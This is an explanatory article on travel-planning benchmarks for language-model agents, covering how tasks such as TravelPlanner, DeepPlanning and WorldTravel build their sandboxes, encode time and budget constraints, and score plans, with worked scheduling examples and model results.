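# Travel planning as a test of language-model agents: how the tasks are built, scored and read

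## What a travel-planning test asks of an agent, and why it is used

A travel-planning test measures how well a language-model agent can arrange a trip. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their results before it answers. In the test, the agent receives a request in ordinary language, looks up transport, lodgings, restaurants and sights, and writes an itinerary. A program then checks the itinerary against the request and some rules of common sense. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026) defines the underlying task as turning a traveller's request, often an incomplete one, into a workable series of activities and journeys in time order.

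### From request to checked plan

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most later ones extend or criticise, and it includes an example request with a finished plan. In the request, a party of five wants a seven-day trip from Indianapolis to three Colorado cities of the agent's choice, from 11 to 17 March 2022, on a budget of $15,100. They are bringing pets, so all their lodging must allow them. They also want entire rooms to themselves and hope to find Mexican, Italian, Mediterranean and Indian food.

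Each of these demands is a hard constraint, so a plan that breaks it fails. TravelPlanner has five kinds of hard constraint: budget, room rules (such as pets), room type, cuisine and means of transport. This request uses the first four, since the party states no preference between flying and driving.

The agent works in a sandbox, a fixed collection of data and tools with no access to the live internet. The sandbox holds about four million records, nearly all of them flights. Six search tools cover the cities in a state, the flights between two cities on a date, the road distance and cost between two cities, and the lodgings, restaurants and attractions in a city. For the Colorado trip, a sensible first tool call (one request to one of these tools) is a search for the state's cities. The trip has four legs (out, two between cities, and home), and for each the agent may need both the flights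 and the driving cost. It also needs lodgings, restaurants and attractions for each of the three cities. Xie and colleagues put the reference figure for a seven-day trip at 17 searches, with four for flights, four for distances, and three each for lodgings, restaurants and attractions.

The agent has to save each useful search result in a notebook with a short label. The component that writes the final plan uses only the notebook and the request, so any result the agent didn't save is lost. The test also limits the agent to 30 steps. If every note counts as a step, an agent that made all 17 searches and saved the results one at a time would run out of steps before it wrote a plan. Part of the task is therefore to decide which searches to skip. For example, an agent that settles early on driving can skip the flight searches and finish in time.

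The finished plan for this request came from a human annotator, and it does go by car:

| Day | Route | Driving time and cost | Meals | Sights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indianapolis to Grand Junction | 19 h 21 min, $106 | Dinner | None |
| 2 | Grand Junction | None | All three | Two museums |
| 3 | Grand Junction to Alamosa | 4 h 37 min, $19 | All three | Welcome center, trail system |
| 4 | Alamosa | None | All three | Archery range and two other stops |
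| 5 | Alamosa to Denver | 3 h 38 min, $18 | All three | Denver Zoo |
| 6 | Denver | None | All three | Two museums |
| 7 | Denver to Indianapolis | 15 h 37 min, $87 | Breakfast | None |

The plan contains four drives, three lodgings, 17 restaurants and ten sights, or 34 separate choices. The test's makers supply a reference plan like this one for every request to show that the request has a solution. The OSU NLP Group states on the project page it hosts that no request has a single correct plan and that scripts assess each plan on its own merits.

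When an agent submits a plan, a language model rewrites it in a fixed format, and the scripts (the checker) then check it. Besides the hard constraints, they test eight commonsense constraints, which the request does not state but any usable plan must meet. Every flight, restaurant and lodging must exist in the sandbox. No necessary item may be missing, each activity must be in the city where the party is that day, and the order of cities must make sense. No restaurant or attraction may appear twice. A party that drives out in its own car cannot fly home. The stay at each lodging must meet that lodging's minimum number of nights. A plan passes, and is called feasible, only if it meets every constraint. The Colorado party spends two nights in each city, so the whole plan would fail if its lodging in Alamosa had a three-night minimum.

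"Feasible" has a narrower meaning here than it does for a traveller, because none of the checks covers driving time. To eat dinner in Grand Junction on the first evening, five people and their pets would have to leave Indianapolis in the small hours and drive for more than 19 hours.

### Why the makers chose travel

Xie and colleagues wanted a task closer to the conditions in which people plan, and they chose travel for features already present in the Colorado request. A trip of several days involves many interdependent decisions, with both explicit and unstated constraints. The agent starts out knowing almost none of the relevant facts, so it has to work out what to ask for. *ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds the practical reason that many people want help planning trips.

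Travel planning differs from most tests of tool use because its decisions depend on one another. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that those tests mostly concern one step at a time, such as filtering hotels by their amenities. A total budget applies across all the steps. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that an agent can routinely get any one aspect of the finished itinerary right, but that getting all of them right in the same plan is difficult.

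Travel also suits automatic scoring, because a plan is far easier to check than to find. Checking the Colorado plan takes a few dozen lookups and some addition, but finding it means searching a much larger space. The sandbox holds 5,064 lodgings in 312 cities, about 16 per city on average, so even after three cities are chosen, there are around 4,000 combinations of lodgings, not counting restaurants. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If so, a test with a good checker can also be used to train agents, and it probably won't stay hard for long.

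Checking a plan is easy for a script with access to the database but hard for a language model. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) reports that models could not reliably tell correct TravelPlanner plans from incorrect ones and did poorly even at ranking two plans. Scripts also cannot easily check everything a traveller cares about, and some of the rules they apply depend on human judgement. A script can confirm that no restaurant appears twice, for example, but someone had to decide that repeating a restaurant is a mistake. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people differ about what counts as common sense and that their rules reflect their own consensus.

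Finally, trained people can do the task. Twenty graduate students wrote the reference plans, averaging about 12 minutes per plan. Plans that also fix the times of meals and visits take longer, about 30 minutes according to *TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025). We can't tell from the reference plans how often an ordinary person would succeed at the first attempt, because Xie and colleagues accepted only plans that passed the checker's constraints. Better evidence comes from *WorldTravel* (2026), a harder test set from ByteDance Seed and Humanlaya Data, where people produced feasible plans for most of a sample of 30 tasks.

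### Planning, memory and tool use

Researchers describe travel tests as measuring three abilities, and each of the words has a more modest meaning here than in everyday speech.

Planning means making the choices fit together. An agent might book expensive lodging in Grand Junction that works well for days 1 and 2 but leaves too little money for Denver. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), which proposes a method for such tasks, attributes the difficulty to constraints like a shared budget or the ban on repeated restaurants, where an early choice limits later ones and can make a later day impossible to plan. Constraints that interact this way are called tightly coupled.

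Memory means keeping retrieved facts and running totals correct as the agent works. The agent has to carry the correct flight number or nightly price from the search results to the right line of the itinerary, and track how much of the $15,100 it has spent. Xie and colleagues included the notebook partly to test this and partly to keep the accumulated text within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

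*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test confined to one session requires only short-term memory, because the agent can treat everything so far as context for as long as it fits. To require longer-term memory, it turns 45 TravelPlanner trips into 270 group trips spread over several sessions. In each, one traveller's itinerary is fixed, and five to eight others join one after another. A newcomer may want to share a dinner with someone who joined earlier, or to stay in a hotel rated at least two levels above that person's. The agent can satisfy such a request only if it still has the earlier plans.

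Tool use means requesting the right data with the right arguments. A flight search in TravelPlanner takes a departure city, a destination and a date. The flight data come from 2022, so a search for the correct cities in 2023 returns nothing. Some facts require several calls in sequence. In DeepPlanning, an agent that wants to schedule a ride across town must first fetch the coordinates of the places and then search for transport between them. Zhang and colleagues note that agents easily overlook this.

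Zhang and colleagues divide the abilities differently, into acquiring information, reasoning about local constraints and optimising under global ones. This amounts to tool use plus two levels of planning, with no separate category for memory. Under either division, a mistake may not show which ability failed. If a hotel breaks the budget, the agent may never have looked for a cheaper one, may have found one and lost track of it, or may have added up the costs wrongly. To separate search from the other abilities, Xie and colleagues also run a version of their test that names the destination cities and gives the agent all the necessary data.

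### How travel differs from Blocksworld

Before they used travel planning, researchers usually tested planning on puzzles such as Blocksworld. Coloured blocks stand in stacks on a table, and a hand can pick up, put down, stack or unstack one block at a time. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gave language models such puzzles in plain English. In one puzzle, the red block sits on the blue one and the yellow on the orange, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red. Four moves are enough: unstack the yellow block, put it down, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the red.

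The prompt contains every rule, the full starting position and the single goal, so the agent has nothing to look up and no unstated requirements to meet. This is classical planning, in which the possible actions, initial state and goal are all known in advance. The basic version has no budget.

Valmeekam and colleagues chose such bare tasks because, they argued, it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving something it has read when a task involves everyday knowledge. The same problem arises with travel, since the web is full of Denver itineraries. TravelPlanner reduces this problem in part by assigning real restaurants and lodgings to cities at random, so a model gains nothing from remembering the actual restaurants in Grand Junction. This is why the Colorado party spends its first two nights there at a place called "Lovely 1 BD on the Upper West Side". The attractions are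 in their real cities, so recall may still help with those. Chaudhuri and colleagues object to the random assignment because it makes the geography incoherent.

The case for using travel planning as a test used to rest partly on language models' failure at even small block puzzles. The best models no longer fail at them. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested frontier models on newly generated problems and found that they matched or outperformed the best conventional planning programs. These problems included Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Travel planning still tests whether an agent can search for information and meet unstated requirements, which Blocksworld does not.

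*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) sits between the two. It puts the flight connections in the prompt, so its trip-planning task involves no tools. In one example, a traveller has 14 days for London (four days), Bucharest (five) and Reykjavik (seven), and must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. London has direct flights to both other cities, but there are none between Bucharest and Reykjavik. London therefore has to come in the middle, and the meeting means Bucharest must come last. The stays add up to 16 days, but they fit into 14 because each of the two flight days counts for both cities. The only plan that works is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) classes this as a constraint-satisfaction problem, different in kind from the long action sequences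 of PlanBench, and finds that frontier models have already saturated it.

### The main test sets

Most later test sets keep TravelPlanner's basic structure of a request, a search and a scripted check, but change the parts their makers found too easy or too artificial.

| Test set | Year | Travel tasks | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, Xie and colleagues | 2024 | 1,225 | A searchable sandbox; stated and unstated constraints checked together |
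| NATURAL PLAN, Zheng and colleagues | 2024 | 1,600, plus 2,000 on meetings and calendars | Search results supplied in the prompt; one correct answer per trip |
| ChinaTravel, Shao and colleagues | 2024 | 1,154 written by people, plus synthetic ones | A formal language for constraints; opening hours and scheduling within cities |
| TripCraft, Chaudhuri and colleagues | 2025 | 1,000 | Public transit, events and traveller profiles; graded scores for quality |
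| DeepPlanning, Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 120, each in Chinese and English | Schedules to the minute; obstacles that only a search reveals |
| *WorldTravel* | 2026 | 150 | Facts read from images of web pages; 15 or more tightly coupled constraints on average |
| TREK, Qi and colleagues | 2026 | 800, of which 267 are impossible | Provably impossible requests; traveller needs that the request leaves unstated |

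## How opening hours, connections and budgets limit a plan

Even a day with three stops shows how closely limits on time and money depend on each other. The example uses four timing rules from *WorldTravel* and a budget.

### Four rules about time

In *WorldTravel*'s notation, visit i starts at time sᵢ and finishes at fᵢ, and j is the visit that follows it.

| Rule | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
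| Timed entry | The visit starts at one of the entry times still on sale | sᵢ ∈ Rᵢ |
| Time window | The whole visit falls within the hours when the place is open | [sᵢ, fᵢ] ⊆ Wᵢ |
| Minimum visit length | The visit lasts at least as long as this place and this traveller require | fᵢ − sᵢ ≥ pᵢ |
| Travel and arrival buffer | The next visit starts only after the journey, plus some time at the door | sⱼ ≥ fᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ |

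Here R is the set of bookable times, W the opening hours, p the minimum length, τ the journey time and δ the buffer for queues, security and ticket checks. W can have gaps, as when a restaurant shuts between 15:00 and 18:00. The value of p depends on who is travelling. A thorough museum visit with children needs at least 180 minutes, while older visitors who skip the stairs may need less time than others at the same place. The agent has to work out p from the request.

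One of the test's Berlin tasks shows how little room these rules can leave. A family of four visits the DDR Museum at 10:00 for at least two hours, the Berlin Story Bunker at 14:00 for at least four, and the cathedral at 18:30. They must arrive at each sight 15 minutes early. They can't leave the museum before 12:00 and must reach the bunker by 13:45, so an hour's lunch leaves at most 45 minutes for two journeys. They then have at most 15 minutes to get from the bunker to the cathedral.

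The time-window formula, which requires a visit to end by closing time, is stricter than the instructions that agents receive. The prompt allows any entry time the booking page offers, even if the visit then runs past closing, unless the traveller asks to stay within opening hours, as the Berlin family does. This difference can change which plans are valid.

### The budget as a sum

*WorldTravel*'s list of constraints has no overall budget. It asks only that the agent work out each price correctly, and it treats a wrong price as a lesser fault that doesn't make the plan infeasible. Where a test does set a total budget B, as TravelPlanner does, the limit for n people looks roughly like this:

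n × (tickets + meals + bus fares) + nights × rooms × room price + vehicles × taxi fares ≤ B

Costs grow at different rates as the party gets larger. Qi and colleagues store one nightly price for a room that sleeps two, so a party of n needs n/2 rooms, rounded up. A party of four staying three nights pays for six room-nights, and a fifth person raises that to nine. *WorldTravel* also puts at most two people in a room. It charges €3 a head for a bus but a single fare for a taxi, so an €18 taxi costs three times as much as the bus for two people and the same as the bus for six. Ticket costs don't always rise in proportion to party size either, because a family pass may be cheaper than separate tickets.

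An agent that multiplies everything by the number of people will therefore get the total wrong, and so will one that forgets to multiply.

### A day with three stops

Two travellers leave a station at 09:30 and must be back by 17:45. They want to see three things:

- a tower, open from 09:00 to 13:00, which takes 60 minutes
- a museum, open from 10:00 to 17:00, which takes 120 minutes
- a gallery, which admits visitors only at 11:00 or 15:00 and takes 60 minutes

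Every journey takes 30 minutes by taxi, and no place requires an arrival buffer. The travellers skip lunch.

If the three places were always open, the travellers could visit them in any of the six possible orders and be back at 15:30, because the four journeys and three visits take six hours in total.

The tower's closing time removes three of the six. The tower visit has to start by 12:00, and that is impossible if the travellers go to the museum first or fit it in between the gallery and the tower. The gallery's entry times then remove two more:

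| Order | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tower, museum, gallery | Works. Tower 10:00–11:00, museum 11:30–13:30, an hour's wait, gallery 15:00–16:00, station 16:30 |
| Tower, gallery, museum | They reach the gallery at 11:30 and wait until 15:00. The museum visit would end at 18:30 |
| Gallery, tower, museum | They enter the gallery at 11:00. The tower visit would end at 13:30 |
| Gallery, museum, tower | They reach the tower at 15:00, two hours after it closes |
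| Museum, tower, gallery | The tower visit would end at 13:30 |
| Museum, gallery, tower | They leave the gallery at 16:00, long after the tower closes |

That leaves one order. The museum's closing time rules out the second row, but that order would also miss the 17:45 deadline, so removing the closing time would not allow any other order. Counting constraints can therefore overstate how much they restrict a plan.

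The looser reading of closing time would give the day three solutions instead of one. If the tower sold entry at any time before 13:00 and let visitors finish their hour, they could also go to the gallery, then the tower, then the museum, or follow that order in reverse.

### Adding money to the day

Tickets for the two travellers cost €120 in all. A taxi costs €18 per leg and takes 30 minutes. A bus costs €6 for both of them but takes 60 minutes.

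If they take the bus every time, the day costs €144, the least possible. But they see the tower from 10:30 to 11:30 and the museum from 12:30 to 14:30, and reach the gallery at 15:30, half an hour after the last entry. Replacing any one of the first three buses with a taxi gets them to the gallery at exactly 15:00, for a total of €156. A taxi on the fourth leg also adds €12 but doesn't help, because by then they have missed the gallery.

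With four legs and two ways to travel each one, there are 16 mixes of taxi and bus. The budget determines how many of them are usable:

| Budget | Mixes that fit both the budget and the timetable |
|---|---|
| €155 | 0 |
| €156 | 3 |
| €168 | 9 |
| €180 | 13 |
| €192 | 14 |

The remaining two mixes fail at any price, because both use the bus for all of the first three legs.

On a budget of €155, 14 mixes fit the timetable and only one, the four buses, is affordable, but none meets both constraints. An agent that checked the two constraints separately would find that each can be met and could easily conclude that the request was feasible.

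Choosing the cheapest option at each step, without reconsidering earlier choices, is a greedy method. It fails here because the price of a leg doesn't reflect how that leg affects the rest of the day. The first bus saves €12 and still gets the travellers to the tower in good time. The second saves another €12 and gets them to the museum while it is open. But each bus also uses up 30 minutes of the hour they would otherwise spend waiting outside the gallery, so after two buses they have no spare time for a third.

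A slightly better greedy method would take the cheapest leg that still arrives in time for the next visit. It would choose bus, bus, taxi, bus, which works and costs €156, the lowest possible price. This example therefore shows only that a cruder greedy method fails.

A small change makes the smarter method fail too. Suppose the gallery asked visitors to arrive 15 minutes early, as the Berlin sights do. If the travellers take the bus on both of the first two legs, they leave the museum at 14:30, and even a taxi gets them to the gallery at 15:00, after the 14:45 deadline. Neither bus looks wrong when the agent chooses it. The cheapest plan now uses taxis on two of the first three legs and costs €168. To find it, the agent has to look further ahead than the next stop, or go back and change a leg it has already settled.

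Zhang and colleagues include the same trap in the shopping tasks that accompany their travel tasks. The cheapest basket sometimes contains a more expensive item because that item makes a coupon valid.

### What researchers have proved about the problem

Operations researchers call this kind of task the orienteering problem, after the sport in which competitors try to reach as many control points as they can within a time limit. When they apply it to holidays, they often call it tourist trip design. In the basic version, each place has a reward and each journey takes some time. The aim is to find the route from a start to an end with the largest total reward within the time limit.

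*A survey of the orienteering problem* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also describes the version with time windows, in which a traveller has to wait if they arrive early and cannot make the visit if they arrive late. Whether a route is possible then depends on the order of the stops and the arrival times as well as the total length.

All three stops in the worked day are compulsory, unlike those in the basic orienteering problem. The basic problem always has a valid answer, since the travellers can skip every stop. Shen and colleagues point out that once some visits are compulsory, even finding a valid route can be NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and none exists unless P = NP, which is still an open question.

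Golden and colleagues showed in 1987 that the basic problem is NP-hard. *Optimal Service Commitments in Traveling Salesman Problems with Stochastic Demand* (2026) cites that result and a stronger one from Blum and colleagues (2007), which is that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best reward in every case. This limit is weak in practice, since it excludes only guarantees extremely close to the optimum. The best guarantee that Buchin, Hagedoorn and colleagues report in *Orienteering (with Time Windows) on Restricted Graph Classes* (2024) is much lower, at slightly less than half of the best reward.

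Time windows make planning difficult even on very simple maps. Buchin and colleagues consider places that all lie along one street. If travellers can walk in both directions, planning with time windows is NP-hard, even when they must visit every place and so don't have to choose among them. They may pass a museum before it opens and have to decide whether to wait or come back. On a one-way street they cannot come back, and a fast algorithm finds the best plan.

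A one-way loop, such as a sightseeing bus route, falls between these cases. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if every stop is compulsory and has a single time window, but it becomes NP-hard again if stops can have several windows. The gallery in the worked day is such a stop, because it has two entry times.

In the worked day, unlike on a general map, every taxi ride takes the same 30 minutes, so we can add that time to each visit and ignore geography. The day then becomes a problem of scheduling jobs on a single machine, where the visits are the jobs and the travellers are the machine. Researchers know a good deal about when greedy methods work for this problem.

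If every place is open from the start, a traveller can visit them in order of closing time. Vakhania, Werner and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Overview of Some Single Machine Scheduling Problems* that this order minimises the worst delay, so if any order meets every closing time, this one does. When places also have opening times, the natural extension is to go next to whichever place will be open on arrival and closes soonest.

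With that rule, the travellers find the only order that works for the example day without having to look ahead. At 10:00 they could visit the tower or the museum, and they choose the tower because it closes first. At 11:30 they can enter the museum but not the gallery, so they visit the museum next and the gallery last.

The rule sometimes fails, though. Vakhania and colleagues give an example with two jobs, which can be recast as two 50-minute visits with no travel between them. The first place is open from 10:00 to 11:50 and the second from 10:10 to 11:00. Only the first is open at 10:00, so a traveller following the rule starts there and finishes the second visit 40 minutes after closing. A traveller who waited ten minutes and visited the second place first would finish both on time.

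In that example, the place that opens later also closes earlier. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) shows why this matters, using the related problem of completing as many jobs as possible on time, where each job corresponds to a visit. The problem is NP-hard when opening and closing times are arbitrary, but a fast method exists if places that close earlier never open later. *Scheduling with two non-unit task lengths is NP-complete* (2014) proves that, with arbitrary times, deciding whether all the jobs fit is hard even when they come in only two lengths.

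These results describe how the work grows with the number of stops, so they don't explain why an agent fails on a short day. Three stops have 6 possible orders, five have 120 and ten have about 3.6 million. The Berlin family has three sights and two meals, so an ordinary program could try all 120 orders almost instantly. For basic orienteering without time windows, Shen and colleagues report exact solutions to problems with as many as 7,397 places.

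### Loose and tight coupling

Constraints are loosely coupled if satisfying one leaves most of the options for the others open. The constraints in the worked example of a day can be loosely or tightly coupled, depending on the opening times.

Without opening times, the travellers can choose from six orders and 16 mixes of transport, which makes 96 plans. All 96 work, since even taking four buses brings them back at 17:30. They could therefore choose the order and the transport independently, and taking the cheapest leg each time would give the cheapest day.

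The tower's closing time reduces the 96 plans to 44. Adding the gallery's entry times leaves 14, all with the same order of stops, and a budget of €156 leaves three. Under all three limits, anyone choosing transport needs to know the order of stops, the gallery's entry times and the remaining budget.

Coupling therefore depends on a constraint's value as well as its type. The budget formula is the same at €192 and €156, but the higher budget excludes nothing that the timetable allows, while the lower one excludes 11 of the 14 plans. This is presumably why Xie and colleagues replaced their first budgets, which came from rules of thumb, with budgets based on the costs of the human-written plans. They worried that the old budgets were too generous and left too many feasible plans.

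*WorldTravel* uses the number of fixed entry times as its measure of coupling. Its tasks have between none and five, and most have two or three. To tighten a task, its makers start from a plan that works, then block entry times and reduce the number of tickets on sale until, in many cases, no other plan is possible. (How the number of constraints affects scores is a separate question, which belongs with the design of requests.)

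### Could a greedy method solve the earlier tests?

*WorldTravel* says that TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel often break the problem into independent parts that are "greedy-solvable", meaning that a series of good local choices would produce a good plan. The paper doesn't report running a greedy method on either test or on its own. The claim therefore rests on how the tests are built, and I think it holds for part of TravelPlanner but is doubtful for ChinaTravel.

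TravelPlanner's constraints don't include opening hours, entry times or arrival buffers. Zhang and colleagues similarly complain that it plans by the day rather than the minute. Its three-day trips also go to a single city. For such a trip, a program could discard every lodging that breaks a room rule or requires too long a stay, then take the cheapest one left. It could choose restaurants the same way, without repeating any. It would also have to compare flying with driving for the whole trip and make sure the restaurants cover the requested cuisines. Apart from that, the costs add up item by item, so the cheapest permitted choice for each item gives the cheapest permitted plan. That plan must fit the budget, because the reference plan does. The choices in these trips therefore look loosely coupled, much as *WorldTravel* says.

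On trips of five or seven days, the agent also has to choose two or three cities and decide how long to stay in each. These choices affect transport costs and which lodgings it can use. Xie and colleagues single out the budget and the minimum stay as constraints that force an agent to think about later consequences.

The 2024 comparison also included a greedy program that looked only at cost, and its results are the most direct evidence available on how tightly the constraints are coupled. None of its plans passed every check, but all of them broke at least one commonsense rule, and a greedy program that also respected those rules might do much better. On the travellers' stated demands alone, 31.8% of its plans met every hard constraint on the test set. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the comparison, managed 5.5% when it had to search for its own data and 23.1% when it received the data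 in advance. Buying the cheapest of everything met the travellers' demands more often than the best language model did, which gives little reason to think those demands were tightly coupled.

The case against ChinaTravel is weaker. It has opening hours and schedules within cities, as well as constraints that can span many activities. For example, one caps total spending on meals at 1,000 yuan, and another requires arrival in Shanghai before 18:00 on the second day. Constraints of these kinds made the worked day tight. Shao and colleagues report that language models alone satisfied the constraints on 2.60% of requests written by people, against 37.0% for agents that combined a model with a conventional search program. The gap suggests that the test isn't easy, but it doesn't show whether the constraints are coupled, because many of the remaining difficulties lay in understanding what people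 had asked for.

*WorldTravel*'s tasks need the same scrutiny, because greedy choices can still solve a task that has only one solution. The worked example has only one valid order, and a simple rule finds it. Blocking more entry times could make a task easier. If the tower had tickets only for 10:00, the museum only for 11:30 and the gallery only for 15:00, an agent could read the answer off three booking pages. A task is hard when several times look available at each place but only one combination fits. A baseline that always went to the open place with the earliest closing time would show how many of the 150 tasks are hard in this way, and running it on ChinaTravel would provide a comparison.

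## Building the world the agent searches

An agent can respect a closing time or an entry slot only if it can look it up, so the makers of a test have to build a searchable world as well as a set of constraints. They must decide where the records come from, whether the records can change, what a search returns and how many searches the agent may make, all of which affect what a score means.

### Real or invented records

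Most of these worlds mix collected and invented data. For TravelPlanner, Xie and colleagues took 3.8 million flights, with their real times and distances, from a public dataset covering 1 March to 1 April 2022. They invented the fares by multiplying each distance by a random number between 0.2 and 0.5. One flight can therefore cost 2.5 times as much as another on the same route for no reason, and an agent can't estimate a fare from what it knows about airlines. The restaurants and lodgings come from real Zomato and Airbnb listings, but the researchers moved them to random cities and gave the restaurants random cuisines and the lodgings random house rules.

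Invented prices can also contain mistakes that a real price list would not. The paper lists the cost of driving as the distance multiplied by 1 and the cost of a taxi as the distance multiplied by 0.15, which would make a taxi cheaper than one's own car. Neither factor fits the Colorado reference plan, where a drive of more than 19 hours costs $106, so the published factors are probably wrong.

DeepPlanning stays closer to reality. Zhang and colleagues collected data on popular Chinese tourist cities from the booking service Fliggy, the map service Amap and web searches. Each task has its own sandbox of seven small databases, with 7,708 records on average. These include details that TravelPlanner lacks, such as weekly closing days, the shortest and longest sensible visit to each sight, and whether a flight still has seats. The researchers then edit the data, for example by marking an important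 sight as closed on the day of the visit or leaving too few tickets on a flight, and adjust the alternatives until exactly one best plan remains. An agent that relies on its memory of a real museum's opening hours can therefore be wrong.

With TREK, Qi and colleagues went furthest towards a fully synthetic world. Scripts generated all of its 212,530 records: 107,195 flights, 55,814 attractions, 39,396 hotels and 10,125 hire cars. Only the cities and airports are real. They argue that a program can certify a plan only if prices, coordinates and timetables agree with one another, and that scraped listings don't guarantee this. Real listings also change, and republishing them raises copyright and privacy problems.

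Consistency has a price in realism, as TREK's travel times show. Over a distance of d kilometres, the minimum journey time in minutes is the smaller of two values:

- by land, 15 + d, but never less than 45
- by air, 180 + 60d/700

Under this travel-time rule, flying becomes faster at about 180 km. The agent can query the rule as often as it likes, and the checker uses the same one, so no plan fails because of a travel time the agent couldn't have known. But the rule also gives a travel time of 45 minutes between two museums on the same square. DeepPlanning instead stores a separate distance, duration and cost for each route, and one of its example plans allows five minutes for a 40-metre walk to lunch.

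When the data are invented, an agent can also fail by using what it knows about the real world. Asked to plan a trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki, Amazon's Nova-Pro model booked hotels from TREK's database and then added visits to Hagia Sophia and the White Tower. Both landmarks exist, but neither is in the database, so the plan failed for containing fabricated places. To discourage this, the prompt tells agents that every record is "REAL and CORRECT within this world" and that they must never refuse a task because the data look fake. The test needs that instruction, but a traveller would want an assistant that notices when a listing looks wrong.

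Invented data seem to work nearly as well as real data for measuring whether an agent can fit a plan together, and seem to make the checking more reliable. They are less suitable for judging whether anyone should use the agent to book a holiday.

### Frozen, replayed or live

All the sandboxes above use frozen data, which keeps scores comparable. With live data, a request that was solvable when written could become impossible once a hotel filled up, and nobody could tell whether a lower score came from a worse agent or from fewer available rooms.

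One compromise is to record the responses of live services and replay them. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for TravelBench, a test built on real requests to Amap. Its ten tools include flight and train searches, route planning and weather forecasts. The researchers ran several models with live access to these tools and stored about 200,000 calls with their responses. During a test, an agent that repeats a stored call exactly gets the stored response. If the call differs even slightly, such as "Beijing City" instead of "Beijing", the sandbox finds the eight most similar stored calls, and GPT-4.1 uses them as examples to write a plausible response.

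Such misses are common. Across the four models compared, between 23% and 47% of calls found an exact match on requests that involved a conversation with the user, and between 41% and 61% did on the rest. GPT-5.1 made 8,322 calls across the two sets, and more than two-thirds of them missed, so most of what it read about trains and hotels was a language model's imitation of a real response.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether this matters by running the same four models with live tools. The overall scores, out of 100, changed by only 0.11 to 0.31 points. This small change is good evidence that replaying doesn't distort the scores, but weaker evidence that the imitated responses are accurate. A language model grades most of the answers, partly on how faithfully they report the tool results, so an agent that correctly reports a train the simulator invented loses no points. In addition, a third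 of the overall score comes from requests that the agent should decline in its first response, where tool results matter much less.

Huxiu's *国庆实测AI旅游助手* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site whose title means roughly "AI travel assistants tested for National Day", gives some idea of what live conditions add. Just before the October holiday, its reporters asked four commercial assistants to plan five days in Chongqing for two adults and a child from Beijing, at an easy pace and a moderate cost. All four produced an itinerary within seconds:

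- Fliggy's assistant chose outbound trains that had no tickets left and hotels where most room types were running out. It also included the spot where a train line passes through a building, which would probably restrict visitor numbers over the holiday. It mentioned the crowds but offered no workable alternative.
- Ctrip's assistant listed sights for each day and linked to booking pages, but could not place the orders itself.
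- Tongcheng's assistant offered three outline routes and gave a daily schedule only after a second request.
- Meituan's assistant strung together highly rated sights and restaurants without much thought for the route or the family's stamina.

The trial used a single request, and the verdicts are the reporters' impressions, so it isn't a basis for ranking the assistants. It does show that live data aren't enough, because Fliggy's assistant suggested trains even though Fliggy's own service had data showing they were full.

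A frozen test can catch that mistake if its records include availability. DeepPlanning marks some flights as "Sold Out", and some entry times on *WorldTravel*'s booking pages are unavailable. The flight records in TravelPlanner and TREK have no field for remaining seats, so those tests can't catch it. No frozen test can reproduce change, such as a ticket that sells out between the search and the booking. For this reason, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *VeriTrip* that their results should not be extended to live booking.

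### Tables, documents or web pages

In TravelPlanner, DeepPlanning and TREK, a search returns records with labelled fields. Travellers mostly have to find the same facts on web pages, which may be out of date or contradict one another.

VeriTrip replaces most of the tables with a fixed collection of 8,210 documents and 4,146 images about 15 cities in China and the United States, taken from travel sites and forums. The agent can search the text, open a document or look for images that resemble a photograph in the request. A language model helped remove advertisements and personal details, but was instructed to keep outdated opinions and factual errors. The web pages contained too little reliable information about restaurants, so Xu and colleagues added three tools that return structured records for them.

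Compared with neutral documents, misleading documents about attractions mainly made agents less likely to deliver a readable plan. GPT-4o-mini's delivery rate fell from 57.7% with neutral documents to 49.1% with misleading ones. Qwen-VL-Max's fell from 78.5% to 72.2%, and GPT-4o's only from 74.3% to 73.5%. The share of correct facts in GPT-4o-mini's plans fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

*WorldTravel* covers only 36 attractions, 25 restaurants and 26 hotels across Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence, but it spreads the facts about them over more than 2,000 web pages. Opening hours and prices come from official sites, while sensible visit lengths and queueing times come from travel platforms and reviews. If a museum's official hours are 09:00 to 18:00 and visitors keep mentioning half-hour security queues, the test records both. GPT-5.2 generated the pages and people reviewed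 them.

The agent has eight tools for attractions, restaurants, hotels and routes. In the text setting, these tools return structured descriptions. In the multimodal setting, they return screenshots of the pages, so the agent has to see that an entry time is sold out and combine a booking page with a guide or menu. Seven models took all 150 tasks in both settings:

| Model | Feasible plans, text | Feasible plans, screenshots | Hard constraints broken, text | Hard constraints broken, screenshots |
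|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67% | 19.33% | 21.92% | 33.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.33% | 14.00% | 25.76% | 30.86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.67% | 2.67% | 32.85% | 47.98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67% | 8.00% | 32.87% | 40.10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.00% | 2.67% | 34.43% | 44.51% |
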